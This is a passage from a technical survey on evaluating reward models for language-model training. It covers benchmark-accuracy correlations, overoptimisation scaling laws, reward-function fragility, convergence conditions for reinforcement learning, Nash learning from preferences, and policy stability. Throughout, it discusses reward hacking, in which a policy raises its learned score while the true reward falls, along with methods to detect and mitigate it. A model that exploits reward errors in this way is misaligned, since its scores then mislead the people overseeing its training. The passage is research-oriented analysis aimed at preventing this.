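Many errors are less dangerous than the one in the example. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyse the case in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise, so only part of the apparent gain is real. If σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward and σ that of the noise, the real part is

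σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

The reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly, depends on the same two numbers. Wen and colleagues relate accuracy numerically to the share of the apparent gain that is real, but there is an exact formula for that share, cos²(π(1 − accuracy)). About 90% of the apparent gain is real at 90% accuracy, 50% at 75% accuracy, and only about 10% at 60% accuracy.

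Under these assumptions, the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls, however hard the policy optimises. Real reward models don't always behave this way. Wen and colleagues compared several reward models with two different reference functions while increasing n in best-of-n sampling. The true reward hardly declined with one reference but declined for nearly every reward model with the other, although the accuracies were similar. Accuracy depends only on how many pairs are in the wrong order, so it doesn't distinguish small, scattered mistakes from large ones concentrated at the top.

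### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Several research teams have tested reward models on a benchmark, optimised a language model against each one, and checked whether the reward models with better scores produced better language models.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the share of the attainable gain that a policy achieved when it trained on the other model instead of the true reward.

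In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgements instead. They had nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected responses from the same 128,000 samples, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a new benchmark, used each for best-of-16 sampling on seven standard tasks, and trained language models with 17 of them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on six reward functions, using a stronger reward model as the true reward.

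| Study | Method of optimisation | Reward models | Correlation between accuracy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 10 | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 17 | Low |
| Frick and colleagues | Direct training on chosen and rejected pairs | 9 | 0.77 on their own benchmark, negative on RewardBench |
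| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one pass through the data | 6 | −0.28 on the starting policy's own responses |

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well and the results of reinforcement learning less well. A likely reason is that best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely, which keeps it close to the distribution the benchmark was drawn from.

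The figure of 0.77 is uncertain. It comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found the best predictors by comparing many metrics with the same nine outcomes. The negative result for RewardBench applies only to reward models that already ranked near its top. Four of the nine trained models ended below the untrained Llama model, by margins within the statistical error, so picking a reward model with a high RewardBench score didn't guarantee any improvement.

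In the reinforcement-learning runs of Malik and colleagues, the benchmark identified bad reward models but couldn't rank good ones. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. A developer can find that checkpoint only by evaluating the policy during training.

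### What the benchmarks miss

Part of the problem is that a benchmark uses the wrong prompts and responses. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. In those cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the quality of the trained model, while accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted it much better.

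A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the responses. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on responses from other language models. It ranked 76% of such pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy itself. Reward models with this gap worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while the true reward falls. Testing on responses sampled from the policy does not fully solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test with responses from the model they were going to train, its correlation with the outcome rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

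The quality of the responses mattered more. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs of one of the best available responses and a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. Stronger optimisation soon makes poor responses rare, so tests of a reward function meant for it should focus on whether it can tell good responses from very good ones.

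A reward model with high average accuracy can still be weak in one category, such as mathematics or coding. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy in a model's weakest categories predicted the outcome slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues prove that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly makes training slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. If v is the variance of those scores, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

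Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model gives them 0, 0.98 and 1. The model ranks every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. But for a policy that already chooses mostly between the two better responses, the reward difference is 0.02 instead of 0.5, so its first updates are 25 times smaller. A test with gambles would reveal the fault, because the indifference point of the middle response has moved from 0.5 to 0.98.

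Razin and colleagues built a reward function by shrinking the gaps between responses' true rewards without changing their order. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on several reward models with accuracies of only 60–75%. Over the first few passes, one of the inaccurate models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. Across the six functions, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation for accuracy in the table partly reflects the experiment's design, because one of the six was the artificial function.

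High variance doesn't guarantee a matching rise in the true reward either. When Razin and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise accordingly. The best of the four also differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

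In experiments from 2026, tests of reward models varied widely in how well they predicted the results of training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. In simulated robotics, by contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on unseen trajectories and the performance of the robot it trained. The difference may be because such robot tasks offer far fewer ways to earn a high score than open-ended text does. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks for reward models that must match individual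 users' preferences.

### Training a second policy on the same reward

A policy can behave well even if its reward function is flawed. In many experiments, developers train the two together. The policy produces new behaviour, people compare examples of it, and developers train the reward function on the comparisons. The policy may have learned to behave well from earlier versions of the reward function, or it may never have reached the situations in which the final version is wrong.

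McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward function and training a new policy on it from scratch. One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each.

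More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse, which a test using only the original policy's trajectories would have missed. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so nearly all the comparisons were between two good runs, while with 1 million steps they covered bad, middling and good runs. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward function learns little from the 8-million-step comparisons about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy has to learn first.

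In a second task, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy seldom leaves that room, so the data contain little about the outer one, and the reward network's scores there are largely arbitrary. Sometimes it scores a place in the outer room above everywhere in the inner one, and a new policy goes there. With a single reward network, almost as many new policies did substantially worse than the original as did substantially better.

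These experiments used simulated preferences and simple tasks, and in the room task, training the original policy for longer didn't significantly increase the failures. Michaud, Gleave and Russell had already shown the underlying problem in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), where they trained a reward function that closely matched the true one on its training data but gave very different values elsewhere. They point out that a wrong reward function can still produce the right behaviour in one environment by chance.

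Retraining doesn't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward function with human-style feedback. New policies trained on the corrected functions were nearly optimal in simulators for traffic, blood glucose and pandemic policy. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used during the correction, so they advise using the same number both times. A reward function that passes a test, or even trains one good policy, may therefore be valid only up to a certain amount of training.

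### How the true reward rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to study this limit. A large reward model stands in for human raters and defines the true reward. The researchers train smaller reward models on its choices, then optimise a policy against them while tracking both the true and learned rewards. The true reward usually rises at first and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. This decline in true reward is called overoptimisation.

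For reinforcement learning, the curve fits the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is 2.7 times as far. In terms of the KL divergence, a policy that moves 7.4 times as far as it should loses everything it had gained.

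In those experiments, the KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the true reward. It limited how far the policy moved, much as stopping early would. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount.

The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging quality. Because longer responses can win comparisons without being better, the researchers also tried correcting for length. The correction changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

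### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

A developer who knows that there is a peak still needs to know where it lies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect it to the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

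σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term comes from the limited number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). Once the divergence reaches about log(pM), further optimisation can't add true reward. Because this limit is logarithmic in M, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units.

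To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. For each, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √(log M) explained 95–99% of the variation, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. A line in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels, so the exact form remains uncertain. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

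The theory implies a ceiling but doesn't by itself imply a decline. If each score were the average true reward given all the evidence, a policy that chose responses by score would on average earn a true reward equal to the score. A response that no comparison covered would get an average score, so the policy would never favour it. The decline happens because a neural network can give an unfamiliar response a confident, very high score.

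### Finding the errors before training exploits them

A developer with a fixed number of human judgements can use them better on the highest-scoring responses than on random samples, because training will move towards high scores. In the example with 1,000 responses, 300 random checks find the bad response only 26% of the time. Suppose the developer instead draws 3,000 responses, scores them all with the reward model, and asks a person to check only the one with the highest score. This finds the bad response 95% of the time with a single human judgement, and the scoring takes little compute.

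Sampling can't reach responses with a probability of one in a billion, so the developer has to search for high scores directly, for example with the gradient-based rewording described earlier or by training a policy only to find faults. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a stronger search might have found something.

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is by training several reward models on different samples of the data and comparing their scores. Suppose five models all give the ordinary responses 1 but give the bad one 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The bad response averages 0.7, which is less than 1, so training on the average avoids it. In the two-room task of McKinney and colleagues, averaging five networks eliminated the failures, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging works there because networks disagree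 most where they have no data. It doesn't help when all the models share an error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A more cautious version lowers each score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues cite Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), who show theoretically that a policy trained on these pessimistic scores can succeed where one trained on the best-fitting scores fails. This approach needs less coverage, but the data must still cover the behaviour of a good policy.

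The developer can also limit optimisation, with a small n, a high β or an early stop, but the improvement will be smaller. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical argument for accepting this trade-off. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed but slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. In practice, the right amount is difficult to find without knowing the true reward.

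Testing again during training helps. Suppose the developer lowers β in stages and checks 300 fresh responses from the current policy each time. The chance of finding the bad response is 26% at the start, 56% at β = 1, 89% at β = 0.5 and almost 100% at β = 0.2. The developer will probably have found the fault by β = 0.5, when the average true reward has fallen only to 0.99. The sudden drop comes later, between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The developer would miss the warning if the stages were too far apart or if the raters couldn't tell that the response is bad.

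Once the developer finds such a response, they add it to the training data with its correct label and retrain the reward model. The HalfCheetah result is a reason to keep the earlier comparisons too. If fresh samples from an improving policy gradually replace them, the reward model becomes accurate on good behaviour but stops scoring bad behaviour correctly.

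## Whether the axioms make reinforcement learning converge

After a developer chooses a reward function, a learning algorithm still has to find a policy that earns the reward. Training converges if the value estimates or the policy settle as it continues. Learners can fail to converge even when the reward is coherent. Cyclic preferences could keep a learner going in circles forever, but learners can also converge when trained on them.

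### What convergence proofs assume

The classic proofs cover tasks with finitely many states and actions. Let Q(s, a) be the learner's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The Bellman update replaces every estimate with

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

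Suppose two tables of estimates differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima in any state then differ by at most d, and averaging over next states can't increase that difference. Discounting multiplies this difference by γ, and the reward cancels because it is the same for both tables, so the updated tables differ by at most γd. If γ is below 1, the update is a contraction. It leaves only the table of true optimal values unchanged, and repeated updates bring any other table closer to it. At γ = 0.9, the largest error falls below 1% of its original size after 44 updates.

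Because the reward cancels, the driving reward with every sign reversed has the same convergence guarantee as the original.

A learner usually doesn't know the probabilities of the next states, so it can't calculate the expectation. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, instead moves one entry at a time towards a sampled result:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)).

The usual proof that these estimates converge adds three conditions:

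- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step sizes α for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the steps shrink too fast, and the starting estimate keeps half its weight forever. With a constant step of 0.1, random rewards keep changing the estimate forever.

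None of these conditions follows from the vNM axioms. The axioms require a finite utility for each outcome but set no common limit for all outcomes. They don't involve discounting, and even with temporal γ-indifference the discount can equal 1. Bowling and colleagues explicitly include tasks whose total reward grows without bound. How often the learner visits each state and how large its steps are depend on the algorithm, not on preferences.

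### A discount above one

Pitis, whose axioms allow a discount above 1, works through a variant of his Cliff Example. An agent that tries to stay on the high path earns 25 per step with a discount of 1.2, but half the time it slips to the middle path. It then jumps to the low path, which makes the position after a slip worth 80. The value U of this plan satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never slipping is zero.

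The contraction argument fails here. Suppose the estimates for all three paths are too high by 1. One update of the values for this plan raises the error on the high path to 1.2, and a second raises it to 1.26. The errors on the other two paths shrink by 10% with each update, so the error on the high path then starts to fall, drops below 1 at the seventh update and eventually disappears.

A discount below 1 at every step is thus sufficient but not necessary for the values of a fixed policy to converge. Pitis proves a general result of this kind for tasks with finitely many states, but his proof relies on an axiom that the vNM axioms don't include, which is that the influence of the distant future fades. The proof also assumes a fixed policy, while a learner changes its policy during training. He leaves a rigorous analysis of learning algorithms to later work.

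### Coherent rewards without convergence

Sometimes there is no best policy to converge to. Suppose an agent can stop at any step, with no discounting. Stopping at step n gives a return of 1 − 1/n, and never stopping gives 0. All returns lie between 0 and 1, so the axioms hold. But stopping one step later always gives a higher return. Stopping at random doesn't help, because the average return is still below 1 and stopping at a late enough fixed step beats it. A learner that keeps improving its policy by waiting longer approaches the policy of never stopping, which has a return of 0.

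With a discount of 0.9 per step of waiting, the best choice is to stop at step 4. Pitis's axiom about the distant future also rules out the undiscounted task. It requires the value of stopping after n steps to approach the value of waiting forever as n grows, but without discounting, the value of stopping after n steps approaches 1 and the value of waiting forever is 0.

In endless tasks, some policies may not be comparable. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its expected total reward is at least as high at every step. Suppose one policy always earns 0, and another earns 1, −2, 2, −2, 2 and so on. The second policy's total alternates between 1 and −1, so neither policy stays ahead and the rule doesn't rank them, even though the preferences over finite histories are complete.

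Value estimates can also diverge. This can happen when the learner can't store a separate estimate for each state and instead calculates all of them from shared parameters, as a neural network does. In an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, every reward is zero, so all policies are equally good and every estimate should be zero. The learner has a single parameter w. It estimates the value of one state as w and that of the state that follows it as 2w. Updating only the first state gives

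w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w) = w(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so 100 updates raise it from 1 to about 2,200. If the task ended at the second state and the learner also updated that state, that update would multiply w by 0.6, and one update of each state would shrink w by about a third. w diverges because the learner updates the first state without the second, as can happen when its data come from a different policy.

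Even if the estimates stay bounded, the policy may never settle. Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B but can't tell them apart, so it keeps one estimate for moving left and one for moving right. Left always leads to room A and right to room B. In room A, moving right earns a reward of 1 and moving left earns 0. In room B, the rewards are reversed. If the robot chooses left 90% of the time, it spends 90% of its time in room A. Moving right then earns 0.9 on average and moving left only 0.1, so the robot switches to right. It then spends most of its time in room B, where left earns more, and switches back.

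The learner in this example could be using SARSA, which updates each estimate from the action it takes next. Geoffrey Gordon described this kind of oscillation in SARSA in the 1990s and called it chattering. He later proved that one version of SARSA stays within a bounded region when its estimates are weighted sums of features, which rules out divergence but not the switching. The reward in the two-room example depends only on the room and the action, so it satisfies temporal γ-indifference as well as the vNM axioms.

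### Environments that respond to the policy

The proofs also assume that the environment doesn't change when the policy does. A self-driving car may violate this assumption. If other drivers learn that it always gives way, they may cut in more often, which lowers the reward for careful driving. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments that respond directly to the probabilities in their policy.

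The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take one opaque box, or that box and a transparent one. In the version that Bell and colleagues analyse, the transparent box holds 5. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, depending on what a predictor expects from the agent's policy. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability q, the predictor fills it with probability q. One box is then worth 10q and two boxes are worth 10q + 5, so two boxes always pay 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

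q · 10q + (1−q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner converges, it converges to such a policy in the states it keeps visiting. The proof assumes that the learner ends up choosing the actions it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if the policy settles. The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, so a learner that converges earns 5 instead of 10. The usual policy-gradient estimate, which compares the rewards of sampled actions, also pushes the policy toward taking both boxes because it ignores the predictor's response.

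They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner takes its top-rated action except for a shrinking share of random choices, so it never mixes evenly and can't converge.

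Softmax learners can mix evenly, because they choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/temperature) and gradually lower the temperature. Bell and colleagues ran them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learners reliably converged to it if the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action task, the Repellor Problem, in which softmax learners almost surely never converge. Its only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third, and learning pushes any nearby policy away from it.

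Some of the evidence is only experimental. One experiment used rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, with rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An ε-greedy learner switched between the three moves in ever longer phases, so even the overall share of each move didn't settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that it never does, and that softmax learners don't converge either. Convergence wouldn't help much in this game, because the only ratifiable policy plays each move a third of the time and loses 3 per round on average, while always playing rock draws every round.

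All these rewards are bounded numbers, and the preferences over outcomes satisfy the axioms. In Death in Damascus, choosing either city for certain is worth 0 and choosing randomly is worth 5. This doesn't violate independence, because randomising changes where Death goes, so the result isn't a mixture of the two original lotteries.

One remedy is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements, for small problems of this kind, an agent that maximizes the lowest expected reward consistent with its beliefs. The method covers tasks with a single state and finitely many outcomes, which are much simpler than driving a car in traffic.

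### Convergence on cyclic preferences

Bell and colleagues note that if an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone. Such a game allows training on preferences that have no consistent ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model that gives the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person prefers response y to response y′. Two policies each produce a response, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its response wins. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

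In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no single response meets this goal, because each loses to one of the others. A policy that chooses each response a third of the time meets it, because A wins against that policy (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 50% of the time, and so do B and C.

Fitting a reward and finding the equilibrium can produce different policies when preferences form an uneven cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. With equal numbers of each comparison, Bradley–Terry scores rank A first, and unpenalised training produces a policy that always gives A, although people prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3, and no response wins more than half its comparisons against this policy.

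To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from a reference policy. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by multiplying powers of their probabilities, which gives an opponent slightly closer to the reference.
2. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ opponent)), where η is the step size, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the new policy.

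Suppose the preferences form the 60% cycle, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, one round changes the current policy's probabilities to about 76%, 11% and 13%, and C gains most because it beats A.

After T rounds with suitably shrinking steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 8 million at τ = 0.01. The proof doesn't require transitivity, but it does require P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) to add up to 1, so a developer whose judge favours the option shown first has to correct for order effects before using the result.

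The theorem concerns the policy at the end of training. Many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all policies so far approaches the equilibrium. In fictitious play, for example, each new policy is the best reply to the average of the earlier ones. When preferences form a cycle, the learner keeps switching between A, C and B while the average approaches equal shares. To use the average, a developer would have to store many past versions of a language model.

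The penalty moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that needs no penalty. The algorithm, optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), updates the policy twice per round and uses the previous comparison as a forecast for the next. When it starts close to "always A" on a cycle of three responses, its progress oscillates at first, and then the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round.

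The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This holds for the incoherent cycles above but not for strict rankings, the most ordinary coherent preferences, because the top response beats all the others and takes all the probability. An earlier proof by Wei and colleagues covers strict rankings because it requires only a unique equilibrium, but its bounds on training time can be exponentially worse.

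The assumption is unrealistic for language models because it fails if even one possible response, such as gibberish, loses to all the others. Where it holds, the guaranteed convergence speed is proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a million responses, that probability is at most one in a million, so its cube is at most 10⁻¹⁸. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms that includes OMWU, even with only two actions.

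Coherence may still speed up learning. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a convergence rate for the final policy that depends on how far the preference function is from a sum of two terms, one for each response. A difference of two scores has this form. If the preference function is close enough to such a sum, a simpler version of the algorithm converges at a geometric rate.

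*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids training. It samples N responses from the reference policy, has a judge compare them in pairs, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. The number of comparisons grows with N².

Reaching an equilibrium doesn't make a policy correct. People who disagree about A, B and C may not want a system that picks one at random. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a more general result that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into a game can always make a given target policy the unique equilibrium, even if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

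### Policy gradients and language models

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The task usually ends after one response, so there is no later state to value and the Bellman contraction is not used. The remaining question is whether following the gradient leads to the best policy.

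The axioms can make reinforcement learning converge if each response has its own adjustable probability. For a fixed prompt, the penalised objective is a concave function of the probabilities and has a single best policy, given by the earlier formula. But the algorithm adjusts parameters, and the objective generally isn't concave in those. Suppose there are two responses, the better one's reward is higher by 1, and there is no penalty. If the better response currently has probability p and the parameter is its log-odds, the gradient is p(1−p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly in the second case.

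For policies with general parameters, there are proofs of convergence to the best policy under further conditions. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, review these results and extend them to preference games. In their basic method, the current policy writes two responses, a judge picks the better one, and the gradient update makes the winner more likely, subject to the KL penalty. They prove that the final policy converges, with high probability, if all of these hold:

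- Small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the policy, and the objective is smooth.
- Whenever the policy is far from optimal, the gradient is large enough to improve it.
- The sampled gradients have limited bias and noise, and the batches grow as training continues.
- The KL penalty is strong enough compared with how quickly the policy responds to its parameters.

The second condition rules out places where training could stall at a bad policy. The conditions on the policy hold for a single prompt with one parameter per response, if the algorithm keeps the probabilities from getting too small. They also hold for some richer policy classes, up to an error that depends on how well the class can represent the necessary updates. Tiapkin and colleagues state that without such structure they can't guarantee convergence to the best policy. Coherence isn't one of the conditions,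 and the judge may have cyclic preferences.

Batches have to grow because the opponent changes with every update. In ordinary reward maximisation the target stays fixed, but here noise in one update also changes the opponent in the next. To limit this, Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the policy close to its previous version. The proof then no longer requires a minimum strength for the KL penalty. For language models, they replace the previous version with a moving average of past parameters. This variant did well in their experiments, but the proof covers only the original algorithm.

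Other methods also differ in practice from the algorithm in their convergence proof. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) examines Direct Nash Optimization, which provably converges to the equilibrium on average. With the practical version, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-corrected win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark. But the practical version adds several design choices, including the use of high-quality responses from GPT-4 Turbo, which also served as the judge. The win rate therefore doesn't show that training reached an equilibrium.

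Munos and colleagues also used an approximation when they trained models to summarise text. A larger language model preferred the summaries from their best version to those from ordinary reward-based training about 60% of the time. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison because the two methods relied on different learned models.

The general theory of gradient methods gives a weaker guarantee for reward-based training of a large neural network. If the objective is smooth, the gradient estimates are unbiased with limited noise, and the step sizes are suitable, the gradient becomes small. The gradient can be small at the best policy, but also at a worse one, or where a good response has become too rare to influence the updates. Developers also clip large updates, reuse samples and stop after a limited number of steps, so even this guarantee may not apply exactly. A levelled-off reward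 curve is therefore weak evidence that training has found the best policy, even if the reward function satisfies every axiom.

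## Whether the resulting policy is stable

A policy may be fragile even after training has settled on it. A slightly different reward function could have produced very different behaviour. The policy may also stop being the best one once people react to it, or pursue a different goal in situations that training didn't cover.

### Small changes in the reward

Suppose a system chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.001, the best policy always takes the second action. If ε = −0.001, it always takes the first. The best achievable reward falls only from 1.001 to 1, but the behaviour changes completely. Both reward functions satisfy all four vNM axioms, as does the reward function with ε = 0, under which every mixture of the two actions is optimal.

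Xu (2025) proves a general version of this contrast in *The Policy Cliff*. As in the two-environment test, changing each reward by at most δ changes the optimal values by at most δ/(1−γ), which is 0.1 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

The best policy has no such limit. When several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the only best action. A policy that chooses evenly among ten tied actions then has to move 90% of its probability to that action. If each state has a single best action, and still does under all nearby reward functions, the best policy changes continuously. With finitely many actions, it doesn't change at all as long as the best action in each state leads the next best by more than 2δ/(1−γ) in value, or 0.2 in the example.

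A jump between tied actions barely changes the learned reward, but it matters when that reward misses a difference people care about. Suppose one response admits a mistake, another hides it, and a reward model scores both at 1. Small random variations in fitting then decide which one an unpenalised policy gives. An ordering test on that pair would reveal the tie before training.

### How much a penalty helps

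The KL penalty prevents such jumps. Under the penalised formula, the odds between two responses depend on the difference in their rewards divided by β. If each reward shifts by at most δ, the difference shifts by at most 2δ, so the odds change by a factor of at most exp(2δ/β). In the example with ε = ±0.001, a policy that starts out choosing both actions equally often and trains with β = 0.05 ends up choosing the second action 50.5% or 49.5% of the time.

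A policy that changes continuously can still change a great deal. The table shows the largest effect of reward errors of up to 0.1:

| β | Largest change in the odds | Example of a response's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 45% to 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 27% to 73% |
| 0.05 | 55 times | 12% to 88% |
| 0.01 | 485 million times | 0.005% to 99.995% |

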